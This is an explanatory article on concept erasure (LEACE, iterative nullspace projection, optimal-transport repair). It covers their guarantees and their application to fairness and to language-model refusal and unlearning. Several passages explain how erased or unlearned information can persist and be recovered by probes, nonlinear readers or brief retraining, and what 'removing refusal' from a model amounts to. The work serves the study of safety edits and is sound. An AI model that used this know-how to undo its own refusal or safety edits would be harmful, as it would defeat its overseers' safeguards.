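# What linear erasure and optimal-transport repair guarantee about removed information, and what follows for safety behaviors

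## What does it mean to remove a concept, and to recover it?

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for editing the numbers a machine learning model computes internally, so that a chosen property of the input no longer shows in them. Researchers developed it mainly for fairness, privacy and the study of how models work. For example, an employer may want a hiring model to make predictions without using gender. Concept erasure also matters for AI safety, because a language model can selectively refuse harmful requests only if its internal numbers distinguish them from harmless ones.

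The two main approaches to removing a concept are linear erasure and optimal-transport repair. Linear erasure deletes a direction in the vector space along which two groups of inputs differ. Optimal-transport repair moves each group's vectors until the two groups have the same distribution. Both come with guarantees, but of different strength. Whether those guarantees apply to making refusal last or permanently deleting dangerous knowledge depends on what counts as removal and on who is trying to undo it.

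### Representations, concepts and readers

A neural network turns an input into vectors of numbers, one for each layer and, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each vector is a representation, written X. A concept Z is a labeled property of the input, such as the gender of the person described in a short biography. An edit is a function r that replaces X with r(X). A reader is any classifier that predicts Z from r(X). An outsider may train one from scratch, and the model's own later layers also count as a reader because they compute the output from r(X).

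He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The hospital wants to edit the representations to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which would disclose earlier treatment. The adversary knows the chest-tube status of some patients in the release, perhaps its own patients, and can train a classifier on them to infer the status of the rest without access to the edit. An edit that defeats only classifiers trained before it was made therefore offers little protection.

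The mean of a group is the average of its vectors, coordinate by coordinate. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together, and it is zero when they have no linear trend in common. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, so its boundary is flat. A nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network, can draw curved or broken boundaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for each group, so a classifier that always picks the larger of two groups scores only 50%. The fairness literature usually reports the balanced error rate, which is one minus balanced accuracy.

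### Guardedness

A concept hidden from one kind of classifier may still be detectable by another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore define removal relative to a class of classifiers. Vectors are guarded with respect to that class if no classifier in it predicts the concept label better than guessing the most common label. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define guardedness in terms of information. Data are guarded if even the best predictor in a permitted family reduces uncertainty about the concept label Z by less than a small number ε.

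*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) made the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, a second parameter. It defines linear guardedness to mean that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss. A loss is convex if the penalty for an averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the separate penalties. Linear guardedness holds exactly when all groups have the same mean representation.

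An example with four points shows how much both parameters matter. Put group A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so the points linearly guard the label, and a logistic regression (the standard linear classifier, with a convex loss) learns zero weights and predicts 50% everywhere. But the product of the two coordinates is +1 for A and −1 for B, so a nonlinear classifier can label every point correctly. Even a linear rule beats chance if we count correct answers, since "A if the coordinates sum to more than 1" gets three of the four points right. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only convex losses, because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. The 2020 definition does count mistakes, so it would not call these points guarded. He and colleagues give a similar warning about scores that measure how well a classifier ranks examples.

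A linear last layer on top of linearly guarded data can still pass the concept on. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that a downstream classifier with two possible answers cannot do this, under a restrictive assumption about the family of readers, but they give a counterexample with four answers. It places clusters in the four quadrants of a plane, much like the points above, and fits a classifier that names the quadrant, which reveals the group. The classifier consists of four weighted sums followed by a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing cannot add information, because that theorem covers readers of unlimited power. For a restricted class of readers, one step of processing can put existing information into a form they can use. Language models choose among thousands of tokens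 through a softmax, so the two-answer theorem offers limited reassurance about them.

If the class contains every possible reader, guardedness becomes distributional erasure, which means r(X) is statistically independent of the concept. Its distribution is then the same in every group, so no reader can beat chance. A constant function achieves this trivially by mapping every input to the same vector, which destroys all other information along with the concept (Saillenfest, 2026, *MUtE*). A useful definition must therefore also limit what else the edit changes. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, call an edit perfectly guarded only if its output is independent of the concept and no other independent output retains more information about the original. Belrose and colleagues instead require the smallest average squared change to X.

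Guardedness also depends on the population. He et al. note that an edit fitted to a sample equalizes the means in that sample, but the means may still differ in new data. Ravfogel, Elazar et al. observe that a collection of biographies can be guarded for gender as a whole while the nurses' biographies within it are not.

### Distances between groups

Distributional erasure needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. Suppose a representation is a single number that equals 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group A and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group B. The event "the value is 0" has probability 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, and no event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.3.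 *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) shows that the lowest balanced error rate of any classifier that predicts the group from the representation is half of one minus this distance. Here that is 35%, or a balanced accuracy of 65%.

Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. In the same example 30% of the mass has to get from 0 to 2, an average of 0.6. (The repair literature mostly uses a version that averages squared distances and takes the square root.)

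Transport distance and total variation distance can give very different results. del Barrio and colleagues consider one group spread evenly over the interval from K to K + 1 and another spread evenly over the interval from −K − 1 to −K. The mass must travel 21 units when K = 10 but only 1.2 when K = 0.1. Total variation distance is 1 in both cases because the sign of a number always identifies its group, so moving the groups closer together doesn't hide any group information until they overlap.

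An optimal transport map is the rule that turns one distribution into another with the least average movement. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. For bell-shaped distributions like these, the map from men's scores to women's preserves rank. A man's score of 500, two standard deviations above the men's mean, becomes 750, two above the women's.

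Repair moves each group's scores to a common target called the barycenter, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to the groups' distributions. In this example, the barycenter with equal weights has mean 475 and standard deviation 75, so the man's 500 and the equally ranked woman's 750 both become 625. The repaired score still shows a person's rank within their group, but no longer shows which group they belong to.

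### Two lineages

The direction-deleting approach began with word embeddings, which assign a fixed vector to each word. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) extracted a gender direction from ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and subtracted it from words that ought to be neutral. Crowd workers then judged 6% of the top 150 generated analogies stereotypical, down from 19%. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues replaced the hand-picked pairs with trained linear classifiers, deleting the direction each classifier used and training another until none succeeded. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection based on group means gives linear guarding comparable to 35 such rounds, and a year later LEACE provided a closed formula for the smallest sufficient edit. The repair approach began with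 US discrimination law, where disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral selection process produces widely different outcomes for different groups. Feldman and colleagues linked this to how well a classifier can predict group membership from the remaining data, and repaired data tables one column at a time. Del Barrio and colleagues extended the repair to many columns jointly, with the Wasserstein barycenter as target. The two approaches were connected early on, as Bolukbasi and colleagues cite Feldman's work and describe their own method as closer to changing the data than to changing the classifier.

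### Three routes to recovery

The most common test trains a new classifier on the edited representations. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, applied it to the 2016 word vectors after the gender direction had been removed. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It recovered the original gender association with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before the edit. Because the test used such strongly gendered words, this figure probably overstates accuracy on an average word. After iterated projection, in the experiments of Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%, as expected from a method designed only to block linear classifiers.

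A model can also recover a removed concept through a path that the edit missed. An edit changes X at one layer and token position, but in a transformer, the design behind today's language models, later layers also draw on other positions, which may carry the same concept. To block every path, the edit must cover a full cut, which is a set of representations that every path from input to output passes through. Belrose and colleagues address this problem by applying their linear edit at each layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Even when the edit covers a full cut, the nonlinear layers after it may still extract the concept if the edit achieves only linear guardedness.

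Further training of the weights changes the model as well as the reader. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model edited to stop producing a memorized secret. A single step of training on the secret brought it back, while fifty steps on other text from the same domain did not. Because retraining on the secret supplies the information again, its return does not by itself prove that the edit had left it in place. A probe, a classifier trained on the internal representations, provides stronger evidence that it had, because it read the edited model perfectly throughout.

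### Information and behavior

That model had stopped acting on information it still held. The difference between unused and removed information comes up constantly in research on unlearning, which aims to undo the effect of chosen training data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes behavioral suppression, where the unwanted outputs stop, from a weakening of the data's traces in the model's representations. True forgetting is a stricter standard than either, requiring that the model behave like one trained from scratch without the data and that its representations hold nothing attributable to that data.

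Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that outputs and representations can come apart completely. A language model's last layer multiplies the representation by a matrix W to get a score for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the sensitive content S shifts the representation along some direction v by an amount μ, with Gaussian noise of variance τ² on top. If a step along v raises every score equally, the softmax cancels the change and the output stays the same. Let ε measure how far W departs from that ideal. Then, if the noise is independent of the content and the context,

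- the output carries at most ε² Var(μ) of information about S;
- the representation carries at least ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²), where N(μ), the entropy power, measures how widely μ varies.

The second bound does not contain W. Setting ε to zero silences the output and leaves the representation as informative as before.

The theorem shows only that such a gap can exist. To see whether real methods produce one, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder at each layer on some of the supposedly forgotten questions and tested it on others. One unlearned model gave 2004 as the year of a certain party, but the decoder a few layers before the output gave the correct year, 2005.

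*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests unlearning by copying features of a forgotten image class from the original model into a middle layer of the unlearned model. If the old prediction returns, the paper classifies the forgetting as suppression rather than deletion. This shows that the later layers can still use those features, but it is weaker evidence that the middle layer had kept them, because the copied features came from the original model.

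If the representations in a full cut carry no information about a concept, the output cannot depend on that concept, but a change in output does not show whether the representations still carry that information. "Removing refusal" can therefore mean two things. A model may stop refusing while its representations still separate harmful from harmless requests, so retraining can build on that distinction. Or the representations may no longer separate the two, and the model must relearn the distinction before it can refuse selectively. A developer who wants dangerous knowledge gone needs to remove the information itself, because a model that only withholds an answer still contains it.

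## What does removing a direction guarantee?

Linear erasure rests on a theorem by Belrose and colleagues. Take a set of representations X with group labels Z, where every group has some members. Four statements about them are then equivalent, so that if one holds, all do:

- X linearly guards Z.
- All groups have the same mean representation.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output in all groups, a fairness condition called statistical parity.

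An edit therefore only has to align the group means, and the other three properties follow.

### Why equal means are enough

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which holds that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average input. Take any linear predictor b + w·X and any convex loss. Within one group the label is fixed, so the group's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction, which is b + w·E[X | Z = z]. If all groups share the same mean m, this average prediction is the same number, b + w·m, in every group. Averaging over the groups gives

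E[loss(b + w·X, Z)] ≥ E[loss(b + w·m, Z)].

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so for every linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well.

We can prove the converse with just one convex loss, the logistic regression loss. Suppose there are two groups and a share p of the examples has Z = 1. The best constant guess is the probability p, which corresponds to zero weights. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is E[(p − Z)X], which equals −Cov(X, Z). If the covariance is not zero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the best constant guess.

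For two groups the covariance also has a simple form. Write δ for the difference of means, E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]. Then

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)δ.

The factor p(1 − p) is a positive number, so the covariance vector points in the same direction as the difference of means.

### The LEACE formula

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, r(x) = Px + b. Adding a constant doesn't change covariance, so Cov(r(X), Z) = P Cov(X, Z). An affine map therefore guards Z exactly when P Cov(X, Z) = 0. Many maps meet this condition, including the useless one that sends every vector to the same point. LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖².

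1. Whiten. Subtract the overall mean μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ of X. The whitened data have variance one in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Project. In the whitened space the covariance with the label points along Wδ. Find each point's component along that direction.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply this component by the inverse of W to return it to the original scale, and subtract it from x.

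For two groups, the steps combine into

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The map moves every point parallel to δ, the difference between the means. The distance depends on the point's component along a different direction, Σ⁻¹δ, which a least-squares regression would use to predict the label. The map therefore uses all the coordinates to estimate how much of the concept a point carries, then subtracts that amount along δ.

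This generally makes LEACE an oblique projection, whereas earlier methods used orthogonal ones. Guardedness fixes which direction the map must delete, but not the flat surface where the points land. An orthogonal projection isn't always the least disruptive choice, because although it moves each point to its surface by the shortest route, a different surface can be closer on average.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely points. The first coordinate X₁ and the label Z are independent and each equal to −1 or +1, and the second coordinate is their sum, X₂ = X₁ + Z. The points are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) for Z = +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) for Z = −1. The difference of means is (0, 2), so the orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero. That moves two of the points by 2 and leaves the others in place, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the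 second coordinate with a copy of the first, which is independent of Z but correlated with X₂. Every point moves by 1, so the mean squared change is 1.

For centered data, LEACE moves X by a mean squared distance of ‖δ‖²/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), and orthogonal projection moves it by δᵀΣδ/‖δ‖². The first is never larger than the second, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. They are equal only when the component of X along δ is uncorrelated with the components perpendicular to it.

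The oblique projection that makes the smaller average change can lengthen some vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a map that deletes one feature direction and preserves another exactly must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This minimum is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. An orthogonal projection avoids the stretching but shrinks the feature meant to be preserved, leaving only 19% of its squared length at ρ = 0.9. LEACE does not guarantee that any particular feature is preserved, so this trade-off is not a flaw in its guarantee. But when Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the stretching made the vectors in some models grow until the computation broke down. Mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one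 solved this. Both matrices reduce the covariance to zero, so any mixture of them does too.

### Using the label at the time of the edit

LEACE needs labels only for fitting, and can then edit new inputs without knowing their group. If every input's label is available, a smaller edit is possible, which Belrose and colleagues call Oracle LEACE. It predicts X from Z by linear regression and keeps the residual, plus a constant that preserves the overall mean. EleutherAI, whose members led the work on LEACE, shows in a blog post that for two groups of equal size this amounts to shifting each group by half the difference between their means, so that both means land on the midpoint.

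Oracle LEACE shifts each representation by an amount that depends on its label, so it can add new information about the label to the data. Suppose a representation is a single number, 0 or 1. It equals 1 with probability 0.5 in group A and 0.7 in group B, and the groups are equally large. The best possible classifier has a balanced accuracy of 60%. Oracle LEACE adds 0.1 to everything in A and subtracts 0.1 from everything in B. Both means are now 0.6, but A contains only the values 0.1 and 1.1, and B only −0.1 and 0.9, so a nonlinear classifier can identify every member of both groups. EleutherAI observed a similar effect in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It recommends ordinary LEACE whenever a network will be trained on the result. Ordinary LEACE computes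 its output from the representation alone, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the label.

### When direction ablation is linear erasure

Direction ablation subtracts from each representation x its component along a unit vector v, giving x − (v·x)v. This map is affine, so the covariance test applies. Ablation turns the difference of means δ into δ − (v·δ)v, which is zero only if v is parallel to δ. Ablating the exact difference of means therefore gives linear guardedness at the layer and token position where those means were computed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* proposed this edit earlier under the name Mean Projection.

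The guarantee does not hold for any other direction. If v makes an angle θ with δ, removing v leaves a gap of length ‖δ‖ sin θ between the means. Removing a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to δ still leaves 44% of the gap. How well a linear reader can then separate the groups depends on how widely they spread along the leftover direction. If they hardly vary there, a small gap can separate them completely. A vector taken from another layer or token position, a common choice in work on refusal, may be close to the local difference of means, but the theorem does not ensure that it is.

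Even at the right layer and position, a developer has only estimates of the means. He et al. show that for a strong concept signal, the squared gap that LEACE leaves in new data, measured in whitened coordinates, grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of fitting examples. A representation with twice as many coordinates therefore needs about twice as many examples to keep the gap the same size. They also point out that testing a linear classifier on the fitting data is uninformative, because the classifier scores at chance there by construction.

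*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) examines when ablation is also the smallest possible edit. The paper studies steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding or subtracting a concept vector during generation. Its "erasure mode" is direction ablation with the difference of means as the vector. The paper proves that this mode is the same as LEACE if the vector is scaled to length one and X has mean zero and identity covariance, so that whitening changes nothing.

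These conditions affect the size of the edit, not guardedness. If they fail, ablating the exact difference of means still makes the group means equal, but it may change the representations more than necessary. The formula for two groups shows that the covariance condition is also stricter than necessary. For centered data, the component along δ only needs to be uncorrelated with the rest. If the mean is not zero, ablation also subtracts the mean's component along v. This shifts both groups equally, so it adds to the change in later layers' input without hiding the concept any better.

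Gaintseva and colleagues' experiments give some idea of the damage from ignoring covariance, although they mostly concern switching one concept for another. Switching subtracts a multiple of the component. A multiple of 1 erases it, 2 reverses it, and larger multiples overshoot. At a multiple of 5, plain steering, which ignores covariance, did not reduce toxicity when used to switch Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, from toxicity to helpfulness. It also lowered a score for how well unrelated concepts were preserved, from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. LEACE-based steering kept that score at 8.47 and lowered measured toxicity slightly, from 0.371 to 0.346.

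### A worked example with two groups

Suppose two equally large groups have representations with two independent, normally distributed coordinates. Group Z = 0 has mean (−1, 0) and standard deviations (1, 1). Group Z = 1 has mean (1, 0) and standard deviations (1, 3). Before any edit, a classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate has a balanced accuracy of 84%.

The difference of means is (2, 0) and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE and direction ablation both set the first coordinate to zero. The mean squared change is 2, of which 1 comes from the variance within the groups and 1 from the distance between their means. Oracle LEACE makes a mean squared change of only 1, because it shifts the groups so that their means coincide and keeps the variation within them.

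After the edit, both means are (0, 0) and the concept is linearly guarded. Logistic regression learns zero weights and predicts 50% for everyone. But the edit leaves the second coordinate unchanged, with a standard deviation of 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. A reader that predicts Z = 1 whenever this coordinate is more than 1.57 from zero correctly classifies about 88% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. Its balanced accuracy is about 74%, the highest possible on these distributions.

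That reader is nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A linear rule can also beat chance, because the theorem covers only convex losses and accuracy is not one. Guessing Z = 1 whenever the second coordinate exceeds 1.57 correctly classifies about 94% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, a balanced accuracy of about 62%. Half of group 1 has a negative second coordinate, often far below zero. A predictor whose score rises with the coordinate gets those members badly wrong, which a convex loss penalizes heavily, while accuracy counts each as one mistake however far off it is.

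The theorem also sets no upper limit on that accuracy. Suppose a representation is a single number that equals 1 with probability 0.99 and −99 with probability 0.01 in group A, with the signs reversed in group B. Both means are zero, so the number linearly guards the label, yet its sign identifies the group correctly 99% of the time. Real representations are unlikely to look like this, but a developer who cares about accuracy still has to measure it after the edit, with both linear and nonlinear readers. Quadratic erasure, which equalizes the groups' covariances as well as their means, would remove the signal in the two-group example.

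### INLP and R-LACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an earlier method by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, trains a classifier in each round and deletes its direction. But the direction that best predicts the concept is in general Σ⁻¹δ, and deleting it does not align the means.

The four points (1, 2), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, −2) show how much information INLP can destroy. Since X₂ − X₁ equals Z exactly, a least-squares predictor uses the direction (−1, 1). Deleting that direction moves every point onto the line where the two coordinates are equal. The group means are then (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so the concept is still linearly readable. A second round deletes the remaining line and moves all four points to the origin. This achieves guardedness, but it also erases all other information in the points. The mean squared distance moved is 3, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection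 along δ and 1 for LEACE.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that INLP can delete more than it needs to and proposed R-LACE, which treats erasure as a game. One player picks a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions, and the other picks the linear predictor that best recovers the concept from what remains. When the predictor minimizes squared error, the solution is to delete the covariance direction, and one projection is enough. For classification, they found no closed formula, so they enlarged the set of allowed projections to make it easier to search and alternated small improvements for each player. *LEACE* later proved that deleting the covariance direction is also enough for classification when the concept has two groups.

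The number of INLP rounds is also a poor measure of how widely a model spreads a concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues concluded from their experiments that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace of word vectors. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two independent normal variables: S, whose sign determines the label, and N, which is noise. Iterated erasure stops after one round on the representation (S, N) but takes two on (S + aN, N) when a is nonzero. The two representations hold the same information, since each can be computed from the other, and deleting one well-chosen direction removes the concept completely from either. In simulations with large samples, erasure stopped after one round in all 20 runs on (S, N) and took at least two in all 20 runs on every mixed form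 tested.

The difference can be large on real models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on, 18 in all) from single layers of BERT, a language model from 2018. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and a classifier could still predict the labels better than by always guessing the most common one. Of the three methods tested for erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies, only LEACE brought logistic regression down to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took around a hundred times as long.

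A smaller edit does not always preserve more of what the user wants. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compared erasure methods on four datasets at similarly low levels of linear leakage. For each method, it reported a classifier's accuracy on the main task in the group where the classifier did worst. On a version of the biographies data, this accuracy fell from 78.8% without erasure to 59.5% with INLP, LEACE or R-LACE. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background often gives away the type of bird, it fell from 56.5% to 27.9% with INLP, 13.7% with LEACE and 14.6% with R-LACE.

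One reason may be that LEACE's advantage depends on what comes after the edit. He and colleagues cite a result that if two projections delete the same direction, an unregularized linear classifier retrained on the output of either one makes the same predictions. The classifier can compensate for any difference in where the projections move the points. A language model's later layers are not retrained, so the size of the edit still matters for them.

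### The biographies experiment

In the best-known early test of LEACE, Belrose and colleagues examined whether erasing gender makes a classifier fairer. They took short biographies labeled with gender and profession and used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's final-layer representation of each one. They then measured how well logistic regression predicted profession. The true-positive-rate gap is the difference between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identifies members of a profession, combined over all professions.

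| | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, profession classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The edit lowered accuracy by two points and cut the gap by more than half. But refitting the profession classifier on the edited representations reversed about two thirds of that reduction, while raising accuracy by less than one point. Refitting left the representations, and therefore their guardedness, unchanged.

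The theorem doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, so this result is consistent with it. Linear guardedness equalizes the average scores of women and men over the whole population. The true-positive-rate gap compares women and men within one profession, where their mean representations may still differ. The fall to 0.084 was therefore specific to one classifier, and a new one could use the differences that remained.

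He and colleagues prove that if a task and a concept are associated, an edit cannot hide the concept linearly both in the whole population and within each task group, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the task. In their chest X-ray data, the hospital wants to hide chest tubes but not collapsed lungs, and 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs depends, on average, only on the diagnosis. Its mean is then higher among images with a tube, by 77% of the difference between the mean scores for the two diagnoses. Linear guardedness requires the mean to be the same with and without a tube, so the score must either become useless for the diagnosis or vary with the tube among patients who share a diagnosis.

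The X-ray experiments support this. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the edited representations did worse at inferring chest tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the release would have passed a simple audit. But chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The alternative proposed by He et al. aligns the means within each diagnosis and lets the overall means differ. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. The same conflict would arise in a language model if harmful requests were concentrated in certain topics. Aligning the overall means of harmful and harmless requests would then either erase linear information about topic or leave harmfulness linearly readable within some topics.

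## What does optimal-transport repair guarantee?

In the two-group example, a reader could still use the difference in spread to reach a balanced accuracy of 74% after linear erasure. Optimal-transport repair makes the groups' whole distributions equal. If it succeeds completely, no linear or nonlinear reader can beat chance on the repaired data. However, applying the repair requires the group label of every input it changes, whereas LEACE requires labels only for fitting.

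### Disparate impact and statistical parity

The method grew out of a legal problem. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co., the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had required high school diplomas and intelligence tests, which did not mention race but were strongly correlated with it. Feldman and colleagues turned a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission into a definition. A decision rule has disparate impact if the ratio of the disadvantaged group's selection rate to the advantaged group's is 0.8 or less. A ratio of 1, where both groups have the same selection rate, is called statistical parity.

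If a selection rule has disparate impact, its decisions also reveal information about group membership. For example, if a company hires 50% of advantaged applicants and 40% of disadvantaged ones, the ratio is 0.8. A reader that guesses "advantaged" for everyone hired and "disadvantaged" for everyone else is wrong about 50% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group, so its balanced error is 45%. In general, if the rule selects a share a of the disadvantaged group and the ratio is 0.8 or less, this reader's balanced error is at most 1/2 − a/8. Feldman and colleagues built a test on this result. An auditor trains classifiers to predict the group from the remaining data. If the best possible classifier has a balanced error above 1/2 − a/8, no rule that uses this data and selects a share a of the disadvantaged group can have disparate impact.

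The test is weak when the company hires few people. At a selection rate of 1%, the threshold is 49.9%, which is hard to tell from chance. Del Barrio and colleagues show that the ratio of the groups' selection rates is at least 1/(1 + d/a), where d is the total variation distance between the groups and a is the selection rate. If d is 0.01, the ratio cannot fall below 0.98 when a is 50%, but when a is 1% it can fall to 0.5, so the company can hire one group at half the rate of the other even though the groups are nearly identical.

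### The best possible reader

The theorem by del Barrio and colleagues that links total variation distance to balanced error has a short proof. A reader guesses group 1 for representations in some region R and group 0 everywhere else. It is wrong about members of group 0 inside R and members of group 1 outside it, so its balanced error is

½[P₀(R) + 1 − P₁(R)] = ½[1 − (P₁(R) − P₀(R))].

The best reader uses the region R with the largest difference P₁(R) − P₀(R). This region consists of the points where group 1 has the higher probability density. The largest difference is by definition the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁, so the lowest possible balanced error is (1 − total variation)/2.

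After LEACE, the total variation distance between the groups in the two-group example is 0.48, so the best possible classifier can identify the group with 74% accuracy. Total repair reduces the distance to zero and the classifier's accuracy to 50%, which is chance.

If both groups have the same distribution of representations, any region has the same probability in each. A classifier selects whoever falls in a certain region, so it selects equal shares of both groups. This holds for every classifier of the repaired data and every task, including those nobody had in mind during the repair.

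Further processing can't bring the difference between groups back. If h is any function of the repaired data X, then h(X) falls in a given set exactly when X is one of the points that h sends to that set. Every event about h(X) is therefore also an event about X, so the largest difference in probability between groups can't be greater for h(X) than for X. This is the data processing inequality for total variation distance. It also covers random functions, as long as their randomness is independent of the group. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) uses the same property to protect data before training, so that any model can learn from the protected data.

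Later layers of a neural network therefore cannot recover the concept if they receive only repaired representations. Linear guardedness does not guarantee this, as the four-answer softmax showed. The inequality also limits recovery when repair is incomplete. If a distance of 0.1 remains, no later reader can exceed a balanced accuracy of 55%.

Statistical parity is only one standard of fairness. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another are qualified for a loan, and a lender approves 30% of each group. If it approves every qualified applicant in the second group, it can approve at most half of the qualified applicants in the first. The lender then satisfies statistical parity but violates equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among qualified applicants.

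### Repairing one number

For a single numerical attribute, the repair has two steps.

1. Find the person's rank u within their own group, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
2. Replace the person's value with the value at rank u in the target distribution.

If the attribute is continuous, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so the second step gives every group the same distribution. With two groups, the barycenter's value at rank u is the weighted average of the two groups' values at that rank, which is how a man's 500 and a woman's 750 both became 625 in the test-score example. For three or more groups, Feldman and colleagues take the median of the groups' values, which minimizes the total unsquared transport distance, instead of the barycenter's mean, which minimizes squared distances.

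The repair preserves the order of scores within each group, so selecting the top tenth of repaired scores selects the top tenth of each group. Feldman and colleagues compare this to a Texas rule that admits the top 10% of students at every high school to the University of Texas.

They repair tables with several columns one column at a time, which equalizes each column but not the relationships between columns. In the four-point example from the discussion of guardedness, group A is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate already has the same distribution in both groups, so repairing columns separately changes nothing, and the product of the coordinates (1 for A, −1 for B) still identifies each point's group.

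### Repairing several numbers jointly

Del Barrio and colleagues therefore move whole vectors. For two groups, they find the optimal transport map T, which pairs each point x in group 0 with a point T(x) in group 1. If the groups make up shares π₀ and π₁ of the population, x moves a fraction π₁ of the way to T(x), and T(x) moves a fraction π₀ of the way to x. Both land on the same point, and the distribution of these points is the barycenter.

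In the four-point example, we can pair (1, 1) with (1, −1) and (−1, −1) with (−1, 1), then move the points in each pair to their midpoint, (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Every point moves by 1, and the groups then coincide. The other pairing also moves every point by 1, but it preserves the second coordinate instead of the first, so the barycenter is not always unique. It is unique if at least one group has a probability density.

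Finite data cause a further difficulty because a point in one group often has no exact partner in the other. In the earlier example, a number equals 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group A and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group B. To reach the barycenter, 60% of A's zeros must move to 0.5 and 60% of B's twos must move to 1.5, while the other zeros and twos stay. All of A's ones move to 1.5, and all of B's ones move to 0.5. Both groups then take the values 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 with the same probabilities, and the best balanced accuracy falls from 65% to 50%.

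A simpler procedure sends each value to the average of its destinations. This moves A's zeros to 0.3 and B's twos to 1.7, so group A ends up with the values 0.3, 1.5 and 2, and group B with 0, 0.5 and 1.7. The groups share no values, so anyone who sees a person's value can tell which group that person belongs to. Del Barrio and colleagues point out that averaging does not make the groups equal, and they propose splitting each point into weighted copies instead. If each point represents a person, however, copies of the same person may receive different decisions.

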